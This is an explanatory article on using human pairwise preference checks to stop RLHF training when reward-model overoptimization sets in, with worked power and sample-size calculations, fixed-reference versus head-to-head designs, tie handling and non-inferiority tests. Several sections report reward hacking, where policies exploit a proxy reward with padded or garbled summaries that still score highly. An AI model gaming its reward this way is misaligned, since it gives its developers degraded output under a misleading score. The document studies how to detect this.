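# Human preference evaluations as training stop signals: statistical power and cost

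## What is a human preference stop signal, and why would a training run need one?

A human preference stop signal is a rule for ending a language model's training. At intervals, people compare answers from the newest version of the model with answers from an earlier one, and the developers stop the run when people begin to favour the earlier answers. The rule applies to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used way of training models on human judgments. In RLHF, people first choose between pairs of answers, and a separate network called a reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. The language model then trains to earn high scores. This score is called the proxy reward because it replaces human judgment, which would be far too slow to consult at every step.

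If training goes on long enough, the proxy reward may keep rising while people like the answers less, which researchers call overoptimization. A stop signal helps developers notice when this happens. They can then undo the damage by going back to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved earlier in training.

### How people's choices become a reward

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) provides a simple example of human preference evaluation. The team trained models to write very short summaries of posts from the discussion site Reddit. Hired labelers read a post with two candidate summaries and picked the better one. The team released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons.

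For the reward model, the team took a language model and added a final layer that outputs a single number, r. Training adjusts r until the gap between two scores predicts the labelers' choice as well as possible:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two summaries have equal scores, each is predicted to be chosen 50% of the time. If one scores a point higher, it is predicted to be chosen 73% of the time. The prediction depends only on the difference between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the reference summaries, which the posts' authors wrote, have an average score of zero.

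In the optimisation step that follows, the model in training, called the policy, writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring summaries more probable. A main run repeated this for a million summaries, many times the number of comparisons the labelers made in the whole project.

The reward in these runs had a second term. For a post x and a summary y, the policy earned

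r(x, y) − c · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes y and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the model from before the run would have written it. Averaged over the policy's own summaries, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It begins at zero, and its unit here is the nat. The constant c sets the price of moving. In runs against one of the project's reward models, halving c from 0.10 to 0.05 took the final KL divergence from 3.8 to 19 nats. So the penalty does hold a policy back, but somebody has to choose c, and nothing in the formula fixes how far is too far.

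### Why the proxy reward cannot show when to stop

Training maximises the proxy reward, so that reward rises whether or not the policy is improving. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, write that optimising a policy against a fixed reward model almost always improves it by that model's measure, but typically improves it by human judgment only for an initial period. Scoring the policy on fresh prompts does not solve the problem, because the same reward model, with the same errors, does the scoring.

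Some errors in a proxy for quality are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which the proxy equals true quality plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking of answers, so choosing the top-scoring answer does no harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out a less trivial case, in which the proxy equals true quality plus independent random noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then increases both quality and noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of every gain in proxy reward is a gain in true quality. True quality rises more slowly than the proxy, but it never falls if quality and noise are normally distributed.

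Gao and colleagues attribute an actual fall in quality mostly to answers unlike any that the reward model saw in its own training. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model learns to reward length and continues to do so past the point where length helps. The summarization project had already found a similar bias. When labelers edited a summary to make it both better and shorter, the larger of the two main reward models scored the edited version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while other people preferred it in about 76% of cases. A policy trained against such a score drifts toward padding, and the proxy reward rises as it does.

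### The rise and fall: two early experiments

The standard evidence that people notice the decline is a six-year-old experiment by Stiennon and colleagues. They trained a range of policies against an early version of their reward model, varying c so that some policies stayed close to the starting model and others moved very far from it. Labelers then compared summaries from each policy with the reference summaries. Under light optimisation, the policies won more of these comparisons, roughly as the reward model predicted. With more optimisation, their win rate fell below the prediction. Under the heaviest optimisation, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

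The team printed samples from a heavily optimised policy, and the problem is obvious without statistics. In one reference summary, a 28-year-old man in San Jose would like to learn gymnastics. The policy's version begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and goes on to include several question marks and an obscene plea for help. Nearly all the other samples follow the same template, whatever the post was about. They still convey the rough gist, as the team observed, and they received excellent scores.

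This is good evidence that a human win rate can show overoptimization. It is weaker evidence that it would work as a stop signal, because the labelers judged a set of finished policies side by side, rather than watching a single run and deciding whether to let it continue. The most garbled samples also come from the extreme end of the range, and a useful stop signal has to work much earlier, when the answers still look fine.

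Two years later, Gao and colleagues wanted to measure the whole curve, but human labels were too expensive. Estimating a preference rate accurately takes many labels, the effects were small, and fitting a curve requires many measurements. So they replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they defined as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and could measure the gold score at any point with some computation.

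They described the result in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

with R set to zero at the start. The constants α and β depend on the proxy: β shrinks steadily as the reward model grows, and α hardly changes. The formula fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope, but it fitted the rest well. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the curve was R(d) = d(α − βd).

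The peak of the reinforcement learning curve follows from setting its derivative to zero. The derivative is α − β log d − β, so the gold reward is highest where

log d = α/β − 1

and its value there is β times d. If α is three times β, for example, the peak lies at log d = 2, which is a d of about 7.4 and a KL divergence of about 55 nats.

By the same formula, a policy at k times the peak distance keeps a share k(1 − log k) of its best gain. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. A run that peaks at step 1,000 would therefore still have 98% of its best gain at step 1,200, 89% at step 1,500 and 61% at step 2,000, and would lose all of it shortly after step 2,700. Because the early loss is so small, stopping a little late does little harm, but the decline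 is hard to detect as it begins.

A team could not use the formula to compute the stopping point without human checks, because fitting α and β takes gold scores, which in a real run would have to come from people. The KL penalty did not remove the need for those checks either. In this experiment, it left the relation between distance and gold reward unchanged and only made the gold score level off sooner, an effect "akin to early stopping", though the researchers warned that the result might depend on their settings. Using such a penalty amounts to choosing a stopping point in advance, without checking how the model is doing.

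The gold model is also a convenient stand-in for human judgment. Because it is itself a reward model, the proxies' errors relative to it may differ from their errors relative to people. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their design also leaves out the gap between what labelers choose and what people really want.

### What later work adds

The pattern has persisted with newer models and methods. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the whole cycle four times, with new labels and a new reward model in each round, again using a gold model in place of people. Once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats in the first round, the gold score collapsed and ended below zero. The later rounds avoided the collapse, but some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

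Evidence from real users is scarcer. The best recent case is *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 successive versions of Meta's social chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Before version 12 was released, a reward model scored its answers above the previous version's in 70.7% of cases on held-out prompts from user traffic, well above the 50–65% typical of successful versions. In a week-long randomised test on live users, engagement depth, a measure of how much active users used the product, then fell by 2.9%, and engagement breadth barely moved. The team now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning, though that threshold rests largely on one bad release. Engagement is also only an indirect measure of which answer users would choose. Before the release, the same comparison on prompts from internal testers had given version 12 a win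 rate of only 43.7%, so disagreement between two automatic scores can apparently provide some of the information that either score alone lacks.

How far a policy can safely be optimized depends on how many comparisons the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best attainable gain grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their theory suggests letting the KL divergence grow in proportion to that logarithm, which helps set a rough limit before a run. This limit does not locate the peak of a particular run, and the team left tests with human preferences to future work.

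A distance limit can also miss a decline altogether. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal reasoning model at steps 15, 30 and 45 of a 476-step run. Over those checkpoints, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 0.500 to 0.333. The KL divergence at step 45 was below 0.01 nats, thousands of times smaller than the peak in the worked example above. The sample is small, but by the end of training accuracy had fallen further, by 0.43 on a separate count of 320 examples.

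In that run, accuracy was already falling at the first checkpoints measured and may never have risen. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls overoptimization remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. That seems a fair summary of the risk, but it overstates how consistent the shape of the curve is. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that, in theory, quality under methods that select among a model's answers can also improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then recover. A stop rule should therefore not assume that quality will rise and then fall. If quality can dip and recover, some correct detections of a drop will still end a run too soon.

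### The stop rule, step by step

In its basic form the rule is a loop that runs alongside training.

1. Save a checkpoint at a fixed interval, say every 100 training steps.
2. Sample answers. Take prompts that training has not used, and generate one answer to each from the new checkpoint and one from the best earlier checkpoint.
3. Collect comparisons. Show people each pair in random order, without naming the models, and record which answer they choose.
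4. Test for a drop. Count how often the new checkpoint won, and compare the count with a threshold chosen before the run began.
5. Continue or return. If the count is above the threshold, train on, and let the new checkpoint become the one to beat if it has done clearly better. If the count is at or below the threshold, stop, and go back to the best earlier checkpoint.

One round of steps 2 to 5 is a check. The opponent in step 2 can be something other than an earlier checkpoint. Stiennon and colleagues compared every policy with the same reference summaries, which puts all the results on one scale. The disadvantage for a stop rule is that a drop must then be estimated by subtracting one measured rate from another, each with its own sampling error. Comparing two checkpoints head-to-head measures the difference directly.

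Going back to an earlier model, in step 5, matters as much as stopping. When Wolf and colleagues began each new round from the previous round's policy, a policy that had overoptimized badly often failed to recover, even with a reward model trained on fresh labels. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice. Restarting from a checkpoint saved before the decline is a compromise between the two, since it keeps the earlier gains.

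*Autorubric* (2026) gives an example of this loop, with an automatic score against a written rubric in place of human comparisons. It scored a training run every five steps on 81 validation prompts. The average score peaked at 0.795 at step 25 and fell to 0.629 by step 45. *Autorubric* kept the checkpoint from step 25, but chose it only after training. Because there was no stopping rule, the run continued to step 49, and about half of it went unused.

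The obstacle to using human judges for a stop signal is expense. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practical handbook, recommends human evaluation only for choosing the final model, because it is too slow and costly to use during training. Until then, it recommends having a language model judge the comparisons. It does list a rising reward-model score with a flat win rate as a sign of trouble, which is the same idea as a human preference stop signal, but with a cheaper judge.

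### The statistical terms, in one example

Suppose people compare 100 pairs of answers at each check, with no ties allowed. If the new checkpoint's answer wins 44 times, its observed win rate is 44%. Another 100 pairs would give a slightly different figure. The true win rate is the rate we would observe with an unlimited number of comparisons. The margin, δ, is the distance between the true win rate and 50%, so a true win rate of 45% has a margin of 0.05.

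A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that is kept unless the evidence against it is strong enough. Here, the null hypothesis is that people like the two checkpoints equally well, so quality has not fallen and the true win rate is 50%. Even then, the number of wins in 100 comparisons will vary around 50, like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. If the developers decide to stop at 41 wins or fewer, a true win rate of 50% will lead to a stop by chance in about 4.4% of checks. Each of these false alarms ends a run even though quality has not fallen.

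If the true win rate has dropped to 45%, the count is 41 or lower in only about 24% of checks. This probability of detecting a real drop is the check's power, and it depends on the size of the drop. If the true win rate were 35%, the same 100 comparisons would detect the drop about 91% of the time. A looser threshold also raises the power, but it causes more false alarms. Stopping at 44 wins or fewer raises the power against a 45% win rate to about 46% and the false alarm rate to nearly 14%.

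Low power delays detection. If the decline starts just after step 1,000, the win rate stays at 45%, and each check has a 24% chance of catching the decline, the signal comes on average at about the fourth check. This is a detection delay of some 400 steps. On the gold-reward curve that peaks at step 1,000, the run would lose about 7% of its gain during that delay.

A margin of 0.05 may even be optimistic. Before the public launch of Meta's chat model, Nie and colleagues had people compare new versions with their predecessors. The new version won between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time, where the reward model had predicted 53.6% to 57.6%. Each improvement took a full development cycle, and the largest margin was 0.025. Neighbouring checkpoints in a single run will often differ by less.

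## How many comparisons does it take to detect a given drop in win rate?

The number depends mostly on the size of the drop. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in win rate from 50% to 45%, a check needs about 618 comparisons. For the same chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 49%, it needs about 15,500. Both figures assume that the comparisons are independent, with a different prompt for each and unrelated rating errors. If ratings are correlated, the check needs more comparisons.

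### From a coin flip to a sample size

Treat each comparison as the flip of a coin that lands on "win" with probability p. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, one flip has a variance of p(1 − p), which equals 1/4 for a fair coin. Averaging n independent flips divides the variance by n. The observed win rate therefore has a standard error, roughly its typical distance from the true rate, of

√(1/(4n)) = 1/(2√n)

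With 100 comparisons, this is 5 percentage points. Cutting it to 2.5 points takes 400.

The developers stop the run when the observed win rate falls below a threshold set z_α standard errors under 50%, where z_α depends on the false alarm rate α they accept. For α = 5%, z_α is 1.645, because a normally distributed quantity lands more than 1.645 standard errors below its mean 5% of the time.

Now suppose that the true win rate has dropped to 1/2 − δ. Observed win rates then scatter around this lower value, with almost the same standard error as before (at 45%, the variance of one flip is 0.2475 instead of 0.25). For 80% power, 80% of them must land below the threshold, so the threshold has to lie 0.842 standard errors above the true rate. For 90% power, the distance is 1.282. Call this second distance z_β. The margin must be wide enough to hold both distances end to end:

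δ = (z_α + z_β) / (2√n)

Solving for n gives

n = (z_α + z_β)² / (4δ²)

A two-sided test looks for a change in either direction and puts half of α on each side, so the critical value is 1.960 instead of 1.645. The table gives the number of comparisons at a 5% false alarm rate.

| Margin (true win rate) | One-sided, 80% power | One-sided, 90% power | Two-sided, 80% power | Two-sided, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
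| 0.10 (40%) | 155 | 214 | 196 | 263 |
| 0.05 (45%) | 618 | 856 | 785 | 1,051 |
| 0.02 (48%) | 3,864 | 5,352 | 4,906 | 6,567 |
| 0.01 (49%) | 15,456 | 21,410 | 19,622 | 26,269 |

The number of comparisons needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number. The other choices matter less. For a one-sided check, raising power from 80% to 90% requires about 39% more comparisons, and lowering the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% at 80% power raises the number from 618 to about 1,004.

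Solving the same equation for the drop gives the minimum detectable drop for a check with n comparisons. At a one-sided 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, it is 1.243/√n, or 12.4 percentage points for 100 comparisons, 5.6 for 500, 3.9 for 1,000 and 1.8 for 5,000.

The smallest observed drop that ends a run is smaller than the true drop the check can detect 80% of the time. With 618 comparisons, the developers would stop at 288 wins or fewer, an observed win rate of 46.6% or less. If the true win rate were 46.6%, the check would catch the drop only about half the time. The chance reaches 80% when the true rate falls to 45%.

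The margins from Meta's chat model are well below that. Detecting the largest, 0.025, with a one-sided test at 80% power takes about 2,470 comparisons. Detecting the smallest, 0.002, takes about 386,000, roughly six times the number Stiennon and colleagues released from their whole summarization project.

### How large a drop should a check be able to catch?

The gold-reward curve from Gao and colleagues gives a rough idea of how far win rate falls after the peak. For the run that peaks at step 1,000, suppose the peak checkpoint beats the starting model in 75% of comparisons. Under the formula that converts reward differences into choice probabilities, that win rate corresponds to a gain of 1.10 points of reward. Each later checkpoint has lost a known share of that gain, so the same formula gives its win rate against the peak checkpoint.

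| Training step | Share of the gain kept | Win rate against the peak checkpoint | Comparisons for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 98% | 49.5% | 58,000 |
| 1,500 | 89% | 47.0% | 1,750 |
| 1,660 | 82% | 45.0% | 620 |
| 2,000 | 61% | 39.5% | 140 |

No realistic human check will detect the decline at step 1,200, but by then the run has lost almost none of its gain. At step 1,500, a check that a well-funded team could afford becomes useful. A check of 100 comparisons becomes useful only near step 2,000, when the run has lost more than a third of its gain. The exact numbers depend on the assumed 75% and on a curve fitted to a simulated judge. A run with a larger gain would show a larger drop at the same step.

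So the developers should decide how much loss they will tolerate, convert it into a margin, and read off the number of comparisons. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) recommends estimating the margin from a small pilot instead. In its example, one model wins 56% of 50 pilot comparisons, and that margin of 0.06 implies a full study of about 731. But a pilot of 50 has a standard error of 7 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 70%. The true margin could be near zero, favor the other model, or be three times as large. A pilot of this size can identify a huge difference, but it can't distinguish a margin of 0.06 from one of 0.02, which takes nine times as many comparisons to detect.

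### When a one-sided test is enough

A one-sided test suits a stop rule because it assigns the whole false alarm rate to a drop in win rate, the only result that can trigger a stop. At a margin of 0.05 and 80% power, it needs 618 comparisons, while a two-sided test needs 785. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) also uses a one-sided test to check whether a compressed or accelerated language model has lost accuracy.

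Developers have to choose the direction of a one-sided test before they see any results, because choosing it to match the observed win rate doubles the false alarm rate.

Under the stop rule set out earlier, a checkpoint that does clearly better becomes the new one to beat. If the same check is used both to stop runs and to promote checkpoints, a one-sided 5% test in each direction gives a 10% error rate when nothing has changed. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) face a similar problem when they sort each model update into improved, worsened or negligibly different, and they run each one-sided test at half the permitted error rate. A team that wants to promote checkpoints as well as stop runs should therefore use the two-sided columns of the first table.

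### How large the margins are between real models

Lee calculated the margins in two collections of human votes, Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors enter their own prompts and choose between answers from two unnamed models. MT-Bench is a fixed set of prompts with structured tasks. The figures below cover 34 pairs of models in Chatbot Arena with at least 200 votes each, ties excluded, and 15 pairs in MT-Bench. The numbers of judgments are for a two-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate and 90% power.

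| Pair of models | Margin, Chatbot Arena | Judgments needed | Margin, MT-Bench | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.321 | 26 | 0.285 | 32 |
| 25th percentile | 0.190 | 73 | 0.187 | 75 |
| 10th percentile | 0.082 | 395 | 0.047 | 1,175 |

In the typical pair, one model wins 82% of the time (a margin of 0.321), and 26 people are enough to show it. But the votes date from around 2023, when public models differed greatly in quality, and Lee points out that pairs with a clear winner also tended to collect more votes. Successive checkpoints of one training run are more like the pairs with the smallest margins.

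Lee found six Chatbot Arena pairs with margins of 0.10 or less. Their median margin was 0.072, which takes 506 judgments to detect. The three such pairs in MT-Bench had a median margin of 0.037, which takes 1,878. A margin of exactly 0.10 takes only 263, so when Lee at one point gives 500 or more judgments for all margins up to 0.10, that figure describes the median pair rather than the whole group.

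Six pairs and three pairs are very few. Lee's 95% interval for the 10th-percentile margin in Chatbot Arena runs from 0.057 to 0.186, which corresponds to about 810 judgments at the low end and 76 at the high end. However, small margins also occur on BigCodeArena, where people can run the code two models have written before they choose. There, 27 of 66 pairs had margins of 0.10 or less.

Human evaluations are often too small. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card, Henderson and colleagues gave the example of two dialogue systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. A study with 100 people would detect that preference more than 80% of the time, but a study with 25 people would detect it only about 30% of the time. The researchers also surveyed 117 comparisons based on human ratings, from 41 papers at a 2019 conference on language processing. In 69% of the comparisons,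 raters had judged 100 items or fewer. Simulations suggested that the most common design, with three raters and 100 items, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find, as Card and colleagues stressed, and stop signals have the same problem. If developers stop at 41 wins or fewer out of 100 and the true win rate is 45%, every correct stop will show a drop of at least 9 points, nearly double the real drop of 5 points. To measure how much quality has fallen, a team should collect new comparisons after stopping.

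Two years later, Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, reached a similar conclusion about machine translation. They used 4,004 pairwise comparisons of translation systems from Microsoft's internal evaluations, with about 600 ratings per system on a 100-point scale. For English to French, the median difference between systems was 1.2 points, but the evaluations could reliably detect only differences of at least 3.8 points. The median difference was too small to detect reliably in nine of the ten language pairs with the most data. They estimated that increasing power notably would take at least two to three times as many judgments.

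In *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) had people rank news summaries by three models, and concluded that just 50 articles were enough to identify the preferred one. This makes sense for lopsided pairs, such as one in which the weaker model won 21% of the time. It is much less convincing for their closest pair, which split 54% to 46%, because the formula requires about 970 independent comparisons to detect a gap that small. Shaib and colleagues also drew their smaller samples from the same 100 articles that supplied the final answer, so the test could show only that small samples agree with a slightly larger one, not that 100 articles were enough.

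### Which opponent to compare with

Everything so far assumes a head-to-head comparison between the new checkpoint and an earlier one. The alternative is to compare every checkpoint with a fixed reference, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends for comparing several models, but a stop signal needs many more comparisons under this design.

Reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn score differences into choice probabilities. The formula implies that odds multiply across linked comparisons. Suppose the best earlier checkpoint beats the reference 65% of the time, and the new checkpoint beats that earlier checkpoint 45% of the time.

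- The earlier checkpoint's odds against the reference are 0.65/0.35 = 1.857.
- The new checkpoint's odds against the earlier one are 0.45/0.55 = 0.818.
- The new checkpoint's odds against the reference are 1.857 × 0.818 = 1.519, a win rate of 60.3%.

The drop against the reference is 4.7 points, slightly less than the 5 points head-to-head. The second sampling error costs more, because the two variances add up. With p₁ and p₂ for the two win rates, each checkpoint needs

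n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

comparisons, which comes to about 1,310 at a one-sided 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. The head-to-head check needs 618. The team can reuse the earlier checkpoint's 1,310 comparisons at later checks, but each new checkpoint still costs more than twice as much.

The number of comparisons needed also depends on the strength of the reference. If the earlier checkpoint beats the reference 50% of the time, each checkpoint needs about 1,230 comparisons. If it wins 90% of the time, the same decline in quality lowers the win rate by only 2 points, to 88%, and each checkpoint needs about 3,150. An RLHF policy often improves a great deal on its starting model, which makes that model a poor reference late in a run.

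*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in an experiment that compared 22 language models on 750 prompts, using each model in turn as the reference for the others. The judges were also language models, so the results apply only roughly to people. The strongest model, o3, was the worst reference. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, it beat every other model, so those prompts gave no information about which of the others was better. On average, two models received different verdicts on only 45% of prompts when o3 was the reference, compared with 61% when the reference was o3 Mini, a mid-ranked model and the best reference by this measure.

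Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated that if one model does better on 55% of the prompts where the verdicts differ, a one-sided test at 80% power needs 617 such prompts. (The formula above gives 618 because they used the slightly smaller variance at 55%.) Getting that many takes 1,012 prompts in total with the best reference and 1,372 with o3. They advise comparing models directly when there is a natural opponent. For a stop signal, that opponent is the best earlier checkpoint.

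A fixed reference causes another problem when developers choose the best earlier checkpoint by its measured win rate. The highest measured rate is probably inflated by chance, so an equally good later checkpoint will tend to look worse. Comparing the two checkpoints head-to-head with fresh comparisons avoids this bias, though the developers may still have picked the wrong checkpoint as the best.

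The opponent should be the best earlier checkpoint rather than the previous one. Suppose each checkpoint wins 49% of comparisons against the one before it. Detecting that drop takes about 15,500 comparisons at every check, and a team that collects fewer could miss the decline for the whole run. Against the checkpoint from before the decline, the win rate falls further with each step. After five steps it is 45% under the Bradley–Terry model, and detecting that takes 618 comparisons.

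A fixed reference still gives a record of the whole run and doesn't rely on one earlier checkpoint being good. The conversion between the two designs also assumes that preferences are consistent, meaning that if model A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Don-Yehiya and colleagues note that language-model judges often violate this on individual prompts. If people do too, a checkpoint could lose to its predecessor but hold steady against the reference. An occasional comparison with the reference, outside the stop rule, would reveal this.

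### What reusing the same prompts saves

In a head-to-head comparison, both checkpoints answer the same prompt. With a fixed reference, the team has to arrange this by using the same prompts and reference answers for every check. This helps because both checkpoints tend to lose on prompts where the reference answer is hard to beat, and these shared losses cancel when one win rate is subtracted from the other.

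The size of the saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the two checkpoints' results on the same prompt. The term in square brackets in the formula for n becomes

p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

For the fall from 65% to 60.3%, a correlation of 0.3 reduces the 1,310 comparisons per checkpoint to about 920, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces them to about 660. With a correlation of 0.5, the fixed reference is almost as efficient as the head-to-head design.

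*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) measured the saving on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard that scores answers as right or wrong. Accounting for the shared prompts cut the required number by a median factor of 2.15. The same factor would reduce 1,310 to about 610. Human preferences probably give a smaller saving, because two people who see the same pair of answers may disagree, and this noise lowers the correlation.

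The appropriate test is the one-sided McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which the two checkpoints had different results. Let b be the number of prompts where the earlier checkpoint beat the reference and the new one lost, and c the number where the reverse happened. If quality has not changed, each of these b + c prompts is equally likely to fall in either group, so the developers can test whether b is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

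Kübler and colleagues used the test to detect a drop of 0.79 percentage points in measured accuracy when the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 stored some of its internal values at lower precision. A loss at least that lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 trials. Such a small difference was detectable partly because the two versions gave the same result on most questions. Kübler and colleagues also calculated that, in a typical case, ignoring the fact that both models answered the same questions overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. Two checkpoints a few hundred steps apart may also behave alike, but human ratings add noise that an answer key does not.

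Sample-size calculators make it easy to get the saving wrong. Many handle only independent samples, so people may be tempted to multiply the answer for one group by 1 − ρ. Kotawala worked through a case very close to the one above, with win probabilities of 65% and 60%, a correlation of 0.3, a two-sided 5% test and 80% power. The correct sample size is 1,028, but Cohen's 1988 textbook formula, G\*Power and pwr give 736, which this shortcut reduces to 515.

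The error arises because these tools calculate the sample size from the variance of one win rate, while the test concerns the difference between two. Kotawala proved that the resulting sample size approaches half the correct one as the difference shrinks, and small differences are the ones that matter for a stop signal. With 515 prompts instead of 1,028, the power in this example is about 51%, so the check would miss about half of real drops of this size. Kotawala claims that common software makes the mistake easy to make, but not that published evaluations contain it. Using the variance of the difference avoids the error.

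### How ties raise the total

People often find two answers equally good. In Lee's Chatbot Arena data, the median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% among pairs with margins of 0.10 or less. Checkpoints from the same run may tie even more often.

If the team discards ties, the first table gives the number of decisive comparisons it needs, n. With a tie rate of t, the team has to collect n/(1 − t) comparisons in total. At a tie rate of 21.1%, it has to collect about 783 comparisons to get 618 decisive ones.

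Counting each tie as half a win for both sides leads to the same total number of comparisons, because it reduces both the margin and the variance, and the two effects cancel. Lee found that the 10th-percentile margin fell from 0.133 to 0.105 when ties counted as half votes. Putting the smaller margin into the coin-flip formula overstates the requirement, because that formula assumes there are no ties.

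Forbidding ties could be worse than either. If raters who see no difference have to choose and they guess, their guesses shrink the margin and add the variance of a coin flip. At the same tie rate, the requirement rises to n/(1 − t)², or about 993 comparisons. Forcing a choice would help only if the guesses reflect enough real preference to offset the noise. Ties can also make Bradley–Terry scores less reliable. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) reports that rankings based on these scores performed poorly when a large share of comparisons were draws.

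### Why a check without a signal does not show that quality held

Suppose the new checkpoint wins 290 of 618 comparisons. This is two more than the stopping threshold of 288, so training continues. The observed win rate is 46.9%, and its 95% Wilson interval, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends for win rates, runs from 43.0% to 50.9%. The result is compatible with both no drop and a drop of 7 points. More generally, Lee points out that inconclusive human evaluations often reflect too few judgments and do not show that two models are equal.

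Using fewer comparisons makes the problem worse, because a run whose win rate has dropped is more likely to pass. In the earlier example with 100 comparisons, a checkpoint with a true win rate of 45% passes 76% of the time. A team that counted each pass as evidence of quality would have an incentive to use as few comparisons as possible.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The developers first choose a tolerance, the largest drop they would accept. The null hypothesis is that the new checkpoint is worse by at least that much, and the data must reject it for the checkpoint to pass. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) defines the test this way for predictive models, passing a candidate only if a lower confidence bound on its performance relative to the existing model rules out a drop as large as the tolerance. Drug trials have long used this design to show that a new treatment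 is not unacceptably worse than an established one, and the US Food and Drug Administration gives guidance on it in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016).

With a tolerance of 5 points and 618 comparisons, a checkpoint needs at least 299 wins to pass. The two tests divide the possible results into three ranges:

| Wins out of 618 | Test for a drop | Non-inferiority test, 5-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|
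| 288 or fewer | Drop detected | Not passed |
| 289 to 298 | No drop detected | Not passed |
| 299 or more | No drop detected | Passed |

A checkpoint that is exactly as good as its predecessor passes the non-inferiority test about 80% of the time, and one with a true win rate of 45% passes about 5% of the time. The sample size is the same as before because the formula is the same, with the tolerance in place of the margin. But too little data now holds a checkpoint back, whereas before it let the checkpoint through. With 100 comparisons, for example, a checkpoint needs 54 wins to pass, and an equally good one gets that many only about 24% of the time.

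Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, calculated how often each rule would release a new model whose true score is 0.20 below the old one's, when the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. A rule that releases the model unless it detects harm would release it 55.8% of the time, compared with 0.083% for a non-inferiority rule.

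Their simulations support the same conclusion, under conditions unfavorable to the first rule. They scored models separately on up to 32 slices (subsets of the data, such as languages or groups of customers), with 512 examples in each. One slice was worse than the tolerance allowed by only 0.002, too little for any test of that size to detect. With 32 slices, the rule that looked for harm led to release in 99.7% of trials, and the non-inferiority rule in 2.6%. The non-inferiority rule doesn't depend on detecting a violation, because it allows release only when there is positive evidence that the model is within the tolerance.

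*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify uses both tests when it tries out product changes. Spotify runs both a non-inferiority test and a separate one-sided test for deterioration on measures that must not fall by more than a set tolerance. A training run could also use both tests, each for a different decision. The test for a drop is the more natural choice for deciding whether to continue, because a run that had to pass the non-inferiority test at every check would stop without cause one time in five, even with 618 comparisons. The non-inferiority test suits decisions that depend on quality having held, such as releasing a checkpoint.

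Zhang and colleagues' procedure is useful only with enough data. They also tried it on a small public dataset of digits, where a failed test meant keeping the old model. The samples were too small to certify anything, so the procedure kept the old model in every run, even in a follow-up where the new one had better average accuracy.

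## How do rater disagreement and noise change the number?

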